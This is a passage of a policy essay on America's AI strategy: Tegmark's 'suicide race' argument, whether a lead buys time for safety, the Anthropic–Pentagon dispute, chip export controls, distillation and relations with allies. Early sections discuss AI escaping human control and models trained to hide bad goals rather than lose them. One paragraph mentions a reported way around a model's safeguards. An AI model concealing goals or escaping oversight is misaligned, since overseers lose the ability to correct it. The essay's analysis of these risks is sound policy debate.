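Countries also disagree about what AI should do, such as how it should discuss religion or politics. A government that can choose among several suppliers can refuse one whose rules it dislikes, whereas a government with only one supplier must accept its rules or go without AI. Smaller countries might still have little influence, because three or four AI powers could agree on rules among themselves and present them to everyone else.

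### Tegmark's "suicide race"

In *The Hopium Wars*, his attack on the entente, Max Tegmark argues that if the West builds AI as fast as it can, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. They will then probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a suicide race because both sides lose if either builds AGI that no one can control.

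| | America finishes first | China finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control of the AI** | America gains the advantage | China gains the advantage |
| **People lose control of the AI** | Everyone loses | Everyone loses |

The entente is about which column the world ends up in. Tegmark expects the bottom row, where the column makes no difference.

Tegmark bases this on the state of safety research. One approach is to control a system much smarter than its makers, for example by proving mathematically that it will behave as intended. The other is to align it, by giving it goals that match humanity's interests and ensuring it keeps them as it improves. He thinks both are a long way off. Most alignment work, he says, trains models not to say bad things rather than not to have bad goals, and he compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the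 first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and thinks research on aligning such hybrids has barely begun.

Tegmark does not believe a company that says it has a plan for controlling AGI but cannot reveal it to competitors. He argues that if the company lost the race, it would want the winner to be able to control its AI, so it should publish the plan. But a safety method might also reveal how to build a more powerful system, which would give the company a reason to keep it secret.

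Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree with Tegmark that AI could take over, but they expect humans to keep control of it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" the biological risks he expected soon. This makes Tegmark's worry look more urgent, though it does not show that controlling AI is impossible.

A commenter on the essay suggests that the underlying disagreement between the two sides is whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent dictatorship. If the two outcomes are equally bad, America should race when racing brings a 20 percent chance of losing control and holding back brings a 60 percent chance of permanent dictatorship, and hold back when the percentages are reversed. But if America held back and China carried on, the risk of losing control would remain, so Tegmark's position depends on both countries stopping.

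He proposes instead that each government, in its own interest, bar AI it cannot control and keep developing "tool AI", such as systems that discover drugs or drive cars. America and China would then jointly pressure other countries to follow the same rules. This would avoid American dominance but leave two great powers in charge of everyone else.

Tegmark's objection does not apply to every kind of American lead. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also calls a race to superintelligence self-defeating, but notes that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without joining one. The United States could sell the world's best chips and medical AI without racing to build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

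### Would a wide lead buy caution?

Defenders of the entente reply that a wide lead would let America avoid the suicide race, because it could slow down without letting China overtake it. How long it could do so depends on the size of the lead and how much it slows. If a leader six months ahead cut its pace by a quarter while its rival continued at full speed, the rival would catch up in two years, or in one year if the leader cut its pace by half. With a lead of 24 months, the most that Anthropic hopes for, America could work at half speed for four years. It might have longer if China had been copying its work, since China would then slow down too.

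Whether a four-year lead is enough depends on how long it takes to make AGI safe. Tegmark says beneficial AGI would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. If safety takes that long, no lead that anyone has proposed would be enough, but even the present lead might be enough if each model needs only a few extra months of testing.

The leader would also have to use the time for safety, and the companies' record so far is not encouraging. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race against OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a potential market of $30 trillion. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September, and less than three months later Anthropic released a stronger model, Fable 5.2. But he had asked the companies to slow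 down together, and a company that did so alone might lose to its competitors.

Anthropic did make one commitment without waiting for the others. It agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent, because they would work beside people who earned several times as much and might hope to be hired themselves. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the fraudulent energy company Enron. Karpf also accuses Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself, which is unfair because Amodei's June proposal would let the government block dangerous models. But Karpf is right that evaluators have much less influence when no law requires a company to listen to them.

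A national lead may not help an individual company. Even if China were two years behind, Anthropic would still have to worry about OpenAI and Google. Tighter chip controls could widen America's lead over China without giving any American company more time.

The government could end this domestic competition by merging the laboratories. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that this would be a mistake because it would concentrate too much power. Forethought also thinks China might speed up in response, and is unsure whether a single project would be more secure. Having only one project would make it much easier to decide to slow down, but it would also leave fewer people in a position to object if the project misused its lead.

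### Does American leadership mean democratic leadership?

The case for the entente assumes that the leading power would answer to its citizens. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a useful test of that assumption. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, as The Next Web reported in October 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

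The courts have since disagreed, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

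The government has a democratic argument against letting Anthropic set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, because voters choose the president and Congress, not the company's management. A military should also be wary of a supplier that could alter its software. But if a company may not set these limits, the law has to, and American law still lets the government buy personal data in bulk.

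The dispute is evidence both for and against American leadership. An American company sued its government over a military matter and won one of the cases, which is hard to imagine in China. But the government also punished a supplier in a dispute that began with a request for limits on surveillance, and a court let one of the penalties stand.

Amodei's proposals would strengthen these checks. A court or legal review panel could hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or developers could train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight. This would partly replace the soldier who refuses an unlawful order, though whoever trained the weapons would have to be trustworthy too. For companies, he recommends more internal checks, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, may restrain managers but does not answer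 to voters.

Most of this would protect Americans. Amodei's ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover their use against foreign enemies, and he cites Ukraine's defence against Russia as a case where democracies may need them. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, so they have more reason to care how the United States behaves abroad. Waltz notes that democracies rarely fight one another but fight at least their share of wars against other states. They have also undermined elected governments, as the United States did with Salvador Allende's in Chile. A coalition of democracies could be at peace internally and still frighten countries outside it.

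Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that what matters about a state with powerful AI is whether it is aggressive, not whether it is democratic. Its evidence against the United States includes the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland by force. The article overstates its case when it calls China far more trustworthy, since it overlooks Chinese pressure on Taiwan and in the South China Sea. But foreign governments do have to judge a leading AI power mainly by how it treats other countries.

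A democracy leading in AI is still safer than a dictatorship doing so, because its citizens can vote out a bad government. But every later president would inherit a lasting lead, including any who wanted to repeal the limits that Amodei proposes. Congress would need to enact those limits before the United States gained a decisive advantage, because afterwards no other country could insist on them, and a president with an obedient army of drones might be able to ignore voters too.

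## What does each aim mean for export controls and technology sales?

The American government pursues its lead in AI through two policies. Denial means withholding advanced chips and the machines that make them to keep rivals behind. Diffusion means selling the American AI stack so widely that other countries come to depend on it. Officials describe both as ways of winning, but the two conflict when the customer is China, because a sale meant to build dependence also gives China technology that denial is meant to withhold.

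### How each policy is meant to work

Denial targets things that a rival cannot yet make. Chinese laboratories that cannot get the best American-designed chips have to train their models on fewer or weaker ones, and Chinese factories cannot make good substitutes without the right chipmaking machines. Anthropic argues that the effect builds over time, because the country with more chips can run more experiments and so tends to find better algorithms. If AI models take over more of the research, this advantage should grow.

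Under diffusion, each sale helps pay for the next generation of American chips and gives more engineers a reason to learn American software. A sale may also give Washington leverage, depending on the product. A foreign company keeps any chip it has bought, but an American supplier can end a cloud service or a subscription to a model overnight.

Trump's order of July 23, 2025 created a programme to promote diffusion. It directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages covering the whole AI stack for particular countries. The government can support selected packages with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy. Every group has to comply with American export controls, so the programme was not meant for China.

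Denying chips to China can even help American technology spread in other countries. In Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, Chinese companies sell data centres full of older Chinese chips to poorer countries. They can spare those chips because licensed, smuggled and rented American chips meet much of the demand in China. If that is right, Nvidia chips that reach China free Huawei chips to compete with Nvidia elsewhere.

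Sales to China itself are harder to reconcile with denial. They earn American companies money and keep Chinese developers used to American products, but they also supply the input Chinese laboratories lack most.

### From the 2022 controls to the H200

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the present controls on October 7, 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making advanced chips, and could expect to be refused. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips that connected to other chips just slowly enough to be legal. BIS ruled those out a year later with a stricter test of processing power, so Nvidia designed a much weaker chip for China, the H20.

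Chinese companies could still get better chips through other countries. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited the spread of advanced chips by sorting countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries were capped at about 50,000 advanced chips each until 2027, though trusted buyers could get more.

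The rule was a coherent attempt to combine denial with diffusion, because it let American companies sell to most of the world while limiting how many chips could be diverted. But it also capped how much AI more than a hundred countries could build. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes protests from industry and American partners. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

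Its policy on direct sales to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a licence. In July it allowed them again, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue. After meeting Xi Jinping that autumn, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. From January 2026 officials reviewed each application separately, and they approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had the chips made in Taiwan and sent them through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

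Beijing then kept most of the chips out. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Chinese officials had withheld approval for large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The H200 has about as much processing power as Nvidia's H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would have added roughly a fifth to the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can use. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

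Neither a steady desire for market share nor a steady desire for a long lead explains this record. The administration seems to have treated chips partly as something to trade, since it eased the rules while seeking a truce with Beijing over tariffs and rare earths. The tariff on the H200 supports this interpretation, because it gives the American government a quarter of the chip's price without making the chip any less useful to a Chinese laboratory.

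### The rules of late 2026

In November 2026 the administration moved back towards denial. Under a BIS rule that took effect on November 19, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will rent computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100 chips to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses to rate chips, and an H100 scores nearly 16,000. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several small sites.

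American export law covers the movement of chips more clearly than their use, so the rule's main threat to data centres that already have their chips is to future deliveries. Those above the limit must get a licence by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about existing data centres contestable.

The rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule but revived part of its approach. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear the chips will end up in Chinese hands. Buyers with American headquarters are largely exempt, so an American cloud company can build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. When BIS (2026) announced the rule, it promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology", but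 in these five countries the rule also promotes American ownership.

Congress wants to go further. As of December 9, the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three chip measures, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass them within days.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop American companies from selling China chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200, which, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, points out, Washington still allows case by case.
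- The Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict chip-making machines as tightly as the United States does, over the objections of several European governments.

*美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, adds that the bill would give Congress more power to review chip exports and require the Commerce Department to license remote access. That would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a president to trade the controls away.

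| Date | Step | Policy it served |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | First controls on AI chips and chip-making machines | Denial |
| **October 2023** | Stricter test of chip performance | Denial |
| **January 2025** | AI Diffusion Rule sets three tiers of countries | Both |
| **April 2025** | H20 needs a licence | Denial |
| **May 2025** | Government stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Diffusion |
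| **July 2025** | H20 sales allowed again; AI export programme ordered | Diffusion |
| **January 2026** | H200 sales allowed case by case | Diffusion |
| **November 2026** | Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies | Denial |
| **December 2026** | OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH measures near passage | Denial |

A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. Support for stricter controls grew after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to Congress in early December. Members of both parties questioned him about smuggling and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. American prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped to smuggle Nvidia products into China, which the company denies. Lawmakers had been working on the bills for months,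 but the scandal brought them support that strategic arguments had not.

### Have the controls worked?

The controls have certainly limited the number of advanced chips in China, which has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. Their effect on the pace of Chinese AI is much harder to determine, because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have done without them.

Smuggling has weakened the controls a good deal. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that China has about as much smuggled computing power as it has legally imported.

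Renting has mattered even more. It supplies over a third of the computing power available to Chinese companies, by ChinaTalk's count, and was largely legal until November. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer complaining in June that China could dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill he introduced with John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, would have let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily. The November rule is much stricter, but it depends on suppliers knowing who their customers are, so a Chinese laboratory could still try to rent through a company with no visible Chinese parent.

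Chinese developers say the shortage of computing power hurts them. Anthropic cites executives at leading laboratories who worry that it will make China fall further behind. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". These people want to buy more chips, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But their government would rather hear that sanctions have failed, which makes their admissions more believable.

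The controls have held back the most advanced chip-making but have not stopped progress. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips with older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and Anthropic wants to restrict those machines and their maintenance too. A machine that needs regular servicing gives its maker some control after the sale, which is rarely true of a chip.

Critics say that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing had launched its Made in China 2025 plan and a national chip investment fund years before 2022. Those plans did come first, so the controls probably did not create Beijing's ambition. But they did help Huawei gain customers, because companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with inferior Chinese chips while they could freely buy Nvidia's.

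Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and distillation. This argument is hard to disprove, because its defenders can credit the controls when China lags and blame the loopholes when it keeps up. The November rule makes a fairer test possible. If Chinese companies lose most of their rented chips in 2027 and their models then fall a year or more behind, Anthropic will have been right about the value of computing power. If the gap stays at a few months despite that loss, distillation or good research must explain more of China's success than the chips do.

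### Distillation as a policy problem

Chip controls do not stop a Chinese company from training its model on an American model's answers. For a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on chips, those answers cost very little. If an American developer charges $25 for a million tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces, then ten billion tokens, equivalent to about 75,000 long books, would cost $250,000.

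The White House's science office has issued a memo on distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a competitor, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously approved a bill against it. Distillation usually breaks the developer's terms of service, but it is less clear whether it breaks American law. Anthropic wants Congress to state that it is illegal, and to make it easier for American laboratories to warn one another and the government about suspicious accounts. A new law would have little direct force in China, though it could support sanctions against the companies responsible. American developers would also have to explain why rivals may not train on their models' output when the developers themselves trained those models on other people's writing.

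Distillation is difficult to detect because the requests can look like those of an ordinary customer. A developer can look for thousands of accounts asking similar questions, but a careful rival will vary the questions and spread them among resellers. The developer could check every customer's identity, hide the model's reasoning or refuse to serve some countries, but each step makes the product less attractive to honest buyers. Diffusion therefore makes distillation easier, since a company that sells its best model worldwide cannot fully control who trains other models on its outputs.

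Denying chips would help somewhat against distillation, because a laboratory still needs a good deal of computing power to train a model on the answers it has collected from another model. But it needs much less than the original developer used to learn how to produce those answers. If the United States relied on chip controls alone, distillation would probably limit its lead.

### Nvidia's argument for selling

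In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that the United States is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". He also said that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than any other country. That priority for Americans is close to the purpose of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had helped to defeat. The act would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before Chinese ones.

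Huang has argued for years against giving up the Chinese market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes an April interview in which he called doing so "a disservice to our country". Nvidia profits from this view, but the case for it is serious. If China's many top AI researchers all write software for Huawei's chips, new methods may start to work best on those chips, and China will eventually have a complete rival AI stack to sell abroad. If they stay with Nvidia, the revenue pays for American research and Washington can still threaten to withhold the chips.

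Beijing's conduct is the best evidence against Huang's argument. It has left 600,000 good chips in Hong Kong while its own companies are short of them, which shows that it does not intend to stay dependent on Nvidia. The Chinese executive who stressed the importance of American chips also dismissed the idea that importing them would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. If that is right, American sales would give China computing power without making it dependent in the long term. Washington has also cut off sales so often that a sensible Chinese company would not plan to rely on them.

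The choice between the two positions depends largely on the time horizon. If AI begins to speed up its own development within a few years, the chips China has now matter far more than whether it still uses Nvidia's software in 2040. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, a large and loyal market may be worth more than a lead of a few months. People who expect rapid progress therefore have good reason to support denial, but they also have the most reason to worry about how China will react to it.

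### Open-weight models

American companies now use Chinese AI too. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models in the United States (covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years.

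The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Both remedies are fairly modest. A ban covering power grids and defence contractors makes sense because a developer could hide a flaw in a model and tests might not find it. A holiday-rental company could still use Chinese models to save money on customer service. Beijing would have little basis to object, since it keeps foreign technology out of many of its own sensitive systems.

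The dependence is also fairly weak, since Beijing cannot switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. If China stopped releasing new models, Airbnb would lose future improvements and would eventually have to adapt another model.

The United States will find it hard to compete while trying to keep its best AI from China. American laboratories could catch up with the best Chinese open-weight models by releasing the weights of models closer to their strongest, but Chinese laboratories could download them the same day. Huang told the Senate that open models are important to "America's freedom to innovate", and the administration's plan favours them. In November, BIS deleted the export category that the Biden administration had created for the weights of advanced closed models.

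A reasonable compromise would be to release open models that match, but do not exceed, the best Chinese ones. They would give China little that it lacks and would offer American companies and foreign governments an alternative to Chinese models. This would help America's market share but would not lengthen its lead.

### China's own controls

China has responded with export controls of its own. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and the magnets made from them. That October it announced much broader rules, which would have covered some products made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 percent of their value. The October rules closely resemble the American rule that restricts foreign goods made with American technology. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, Beijing suspended the October rules for a year, and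 Trump approved H200 sales soon afterwards. Huang had also been lobbying for those sales, so Chinese pressure may not have been decisive.

China's rare-earth export limits have the same weakness as American chip controls, because each use encourages customers to find another supplier. China has leverage for now because new mines and refineries take years to build.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including ones for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Anything already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry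 said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemptions matter more than the number 23. Beijing wants the power to withhold its best technology, but it is protecting the open-weight models that have won Chinese developers many users abroad. Like Washington, it is therefore trying to combine denial and diffusion. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models closed. If that continues, the controls will cover more of what foreigners want, which would give the American companies in the House report a better reason to look for another supplier than the reason the chairs gave them.

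### What would someone who accepts several AI powers change?

Someone who accepts China as a sovereign great power could keep most of the present chip controls. China has already refused American demands with its present share of computing power, and it would remain a pole without Blackwell chips. The controls conflict with a multipolar order only if they help give the United States enough of a lead to dictate to China. Someone who wants several countries to have AI of similar quality would have to loosen the controls much more and stop trying to hold back Chinese chip-making.

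Under either aim, the United States would keep its measures against smuggling. Any rule that permits some chip sales and forbids others requires tracking where the chips go, and the same tracking could later help verify an agreement with China. The United States could also keep Chinese models out of weapons and power grids, provided it accepted that other countries might exclude American models for the same reason.

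They would drop the goal of the largest possible lead, and with it the exemption for American-owned companies in Brazil, Singapore and the other three countries. Officials worried about smuggling can inspect data centres regardless of who owns them. The exemption mainly makes it harder for those countries to develop their own AI.

The ban on the best chips would need a fixed time limit. The "sliding scale" that Washington abandoned in 2022 let China buy better chips as American ones improved, and the OVERWATCH Act comes close to restoring it. If the Blackwell ban began this month and lasted 18 months, it would end in mid-2028, when those chips will be more than three years old. But 18 months is the bill's minimum, so Chinese planners cannot count on the ban ending. A rule that automatically allowed sales of each generation of chips to China after a set time would keep the United States ahead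 while assuring China that it would not be shut out permanently.

Such a rule would also need to limit how many chips can be sold, since a company can make up for older chips by using more of them. A fixed delay would reassure Beijing only while AI improves at a fairly steady rate. If AI research accelerated sharply, chips three years out of date could leave China too far behind to catch up, and Beijing would want a shorter delay when Washington was least willing to agree to one.

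## What does each aim ask of allies and other countries?

The United States cannot lead in AI by itself. It needs Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory to make its chips, and it needs foreign customers for American technology to become the world's standard. How much independence those countries would have to give up depends on what Washington means by dominance and on what it offers in return.

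### Customer, partner or independent power

A country can relate to American AI as a customer, a partner or an independent power. A customer buys chips, cloud services or models and has no say when the seller or the American government changes the terms. A partner also depends on others but has a say in decisions, usually because it supplies something the others need. An independent AI power can build and run good models without anyone's permission. Governments call this independence "sovereign AI", though many apply the term to much less, such as a national data centre full of American chips.

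To win a large market share, the United States needs other countries only as customers. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described this aim in remarks published by the Hudson Institute: "we must ensure American-led systems are the global default". To keep a lasting lead at the frontier, the United States also needs partners, because it cannot keep chipmaking machines from China unless the countries that build them cooperate. To be able to coerce everyone, it needs customers who have no other supplier, so even a friendly country that became an independent AI power, as France might hope to, would be an obstacle because it could be another supplier.

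A world of several sovereign great powers leaves allies free to choose any of these roles. Anyone who wants several comparable AI powers would have to go further and welcome new AI powers, including allies that compete with American companies.

### What Pax Silica's members have promised

The main American offer to other governments is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, though Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan.

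The members have taken on few obligations. Much of the declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, consists of sentences beginning "we believe" or "we recognize". The signatories see a need to coordinate the enforcement of their own rules on sensitive technology. They also seek to keep their data networks free from control by "countries of concern", which in practice mainly means China. On American AI, they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners". Members have no right to any quantity of chips and no way to file a complaint if they receive none.

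These loose terms protect members and Washington from each other, since nothing in the declaration penalises a member that keeps trading with China. The EU used this freedom when it joined in June 2026. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, recounts that France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls. But the EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, also asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, and did not receive even an informal promise.

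Helberg told the Indian news agency IANS that the initiative was "a two-way street" whose members could help set its priorities (IANS's *AI security* (2026)). There is some evidence for this. On November 15, ten governments signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, and proposed five joint working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes the declaration's central idea as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which members protect their technology together and rely less on outsiders.

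The funding is modest. The State Department announced plans in March to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). A separate project, worth up to $50 million, would check cargo, starting in Panama.

Singapore's experience is a better test of what membership is worth. It was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15. Four days later, the new American export rule took effect, requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore. Washington had reason to worry about smuggling through Singapore, and may have consulted the Singaporean government in private. But being a "trusted partner" did not exempt Singapore from the rule, which suggests that the United States still treats it as a customer rather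 than a partner on chips.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Pax Silica's members learned in June how quickly they could lose access to a model. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Sorting users by nationality on a shared cloud service was impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as apparently the first export control on specific AI models.

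The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published that month, had placed such a cut-off in 2029 (Hendrix 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru*). The Commerce Department soon relented, and access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

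Reiners thinks Europeans drew the wrong lesson. In his view, officials panicked about a reported way around the model's safeguards and used the only tool they had. He argues that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could find better ways than shutting down its own most profitable companies. His account of the motive is persuasive, and the harm to American users did make this order a poor way to coerce allies. But a hospital or bank that loses its software suffers the same harm whether or not the government acted in a panic. And an administration that planned a cut-off in advance could have companies check users' nationality first, which would spare Americans.

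Washington has also deliberately cut people off. Meyers (2026) notes in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* that American sanctions on International Criminal Court officials left judges without access to electronic payments and other services.

### Who can cut off whom in the Gulf?

The Gulf states have land, energy and money but need American chips. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle and others. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

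In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave Gulf companies their first large approval, authorising G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That is about a third of what G42 would receive in one year under the reported agreement. Washington keeps its leverage by releasing chips in batches, since a buyer that breaks the conditions risks losing the next batch.

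The Emirates could respond by withholding electricity from the campus or investment from American companies. This would hurt OpenAI but also leave Abu Dhabi with expensive buildings and a shrinking supply of new chips. The Gulf states are therefore rich customers with some of a partner's bargaining power. Building data centres there also exposes American AI to attack by the Gulf states' enemies. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain.

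### Dutch, Japanese and Korean suppliers

The countries that supply America's chip industry have a better claim to be partners, yet Washington has often treated them as subordinates. After American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan introduced licences for exports of advanced chipmaking machines in 2023. Both governments formally made their own decisions. But the most advanced machines from ASML, a Dutch company, use a light source made in San Diego, so American export rules can apply to them. The Dutch government therefore had to consider what Washington would do if it refused.

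South Korea is less able to refuse. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China that use American equipment, and the companies used to have standing permission to ship that equipment there. In August 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this permission, and it later approved shipments for 2026 under a yearly licence. Because the companies now need new approval every year, a Korean government that quarrels with Washington puts factories worth billions of dollars at risk.

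Allies that follow American policy also risk retaliation from Beijing. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in the Netherlands whose Chinese owner was on an American export blacklist. The Dutch minister cited problems with the company's management, though court papers showed that American officials had pressed for its chief executive to be replaced. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers warned that they might run out of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands to take more such risks.

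| Arrangement | What Washington can withhold | What the other side can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **Subscriptions to American models** | Access, within hours | Only its business |
| **Pax Silica** | Chips and models, since it guarantees neither | Minerals or components, if the member has them |
| **Gulf data centres** | Future chips and American operators | Electricity, land and investment |
| **Dutch and Japanese machines** | American parts and technology | New machines and servicing |
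| **Korean memory** | Licences for Korean factories in China | Memory for American AI chips |

The suppliers' threats are serious in theory, but a country that carried one out would also ruin its own most valuable companies. By contrast, if the United States briefly cut off access to its models, it would lose some sales and goodwill. This difference gives Washington most of its influence, and it would shrink if the suppliers could agree to act together.

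### Europe's attempt at technological sovereignty

Europe starts from a weak position. War on the Rocks reports that European states depend on foreign countries and firms for more than 80 percent of their critical digital products, services and infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, according to Meyers, while European firms' share has fallen from nearly 30 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent.

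The European Commission responded in June 2026 with a Technological Sovereignty Package, whose main part is a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. Governments would assign each service they run in the cloud one of four levels of protection, based on what might happen if a foreign state cut it off or spied on it. Suppliers of low-risk services would have to keep data in the EU, and those handling the most sensitive work would have to prove that no foreign country or company controlled their software. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* notes that analysts of Chinese technology have long called for this kind of protection against companies such as Huawei, and that the Commission is now aiming it at American ones.

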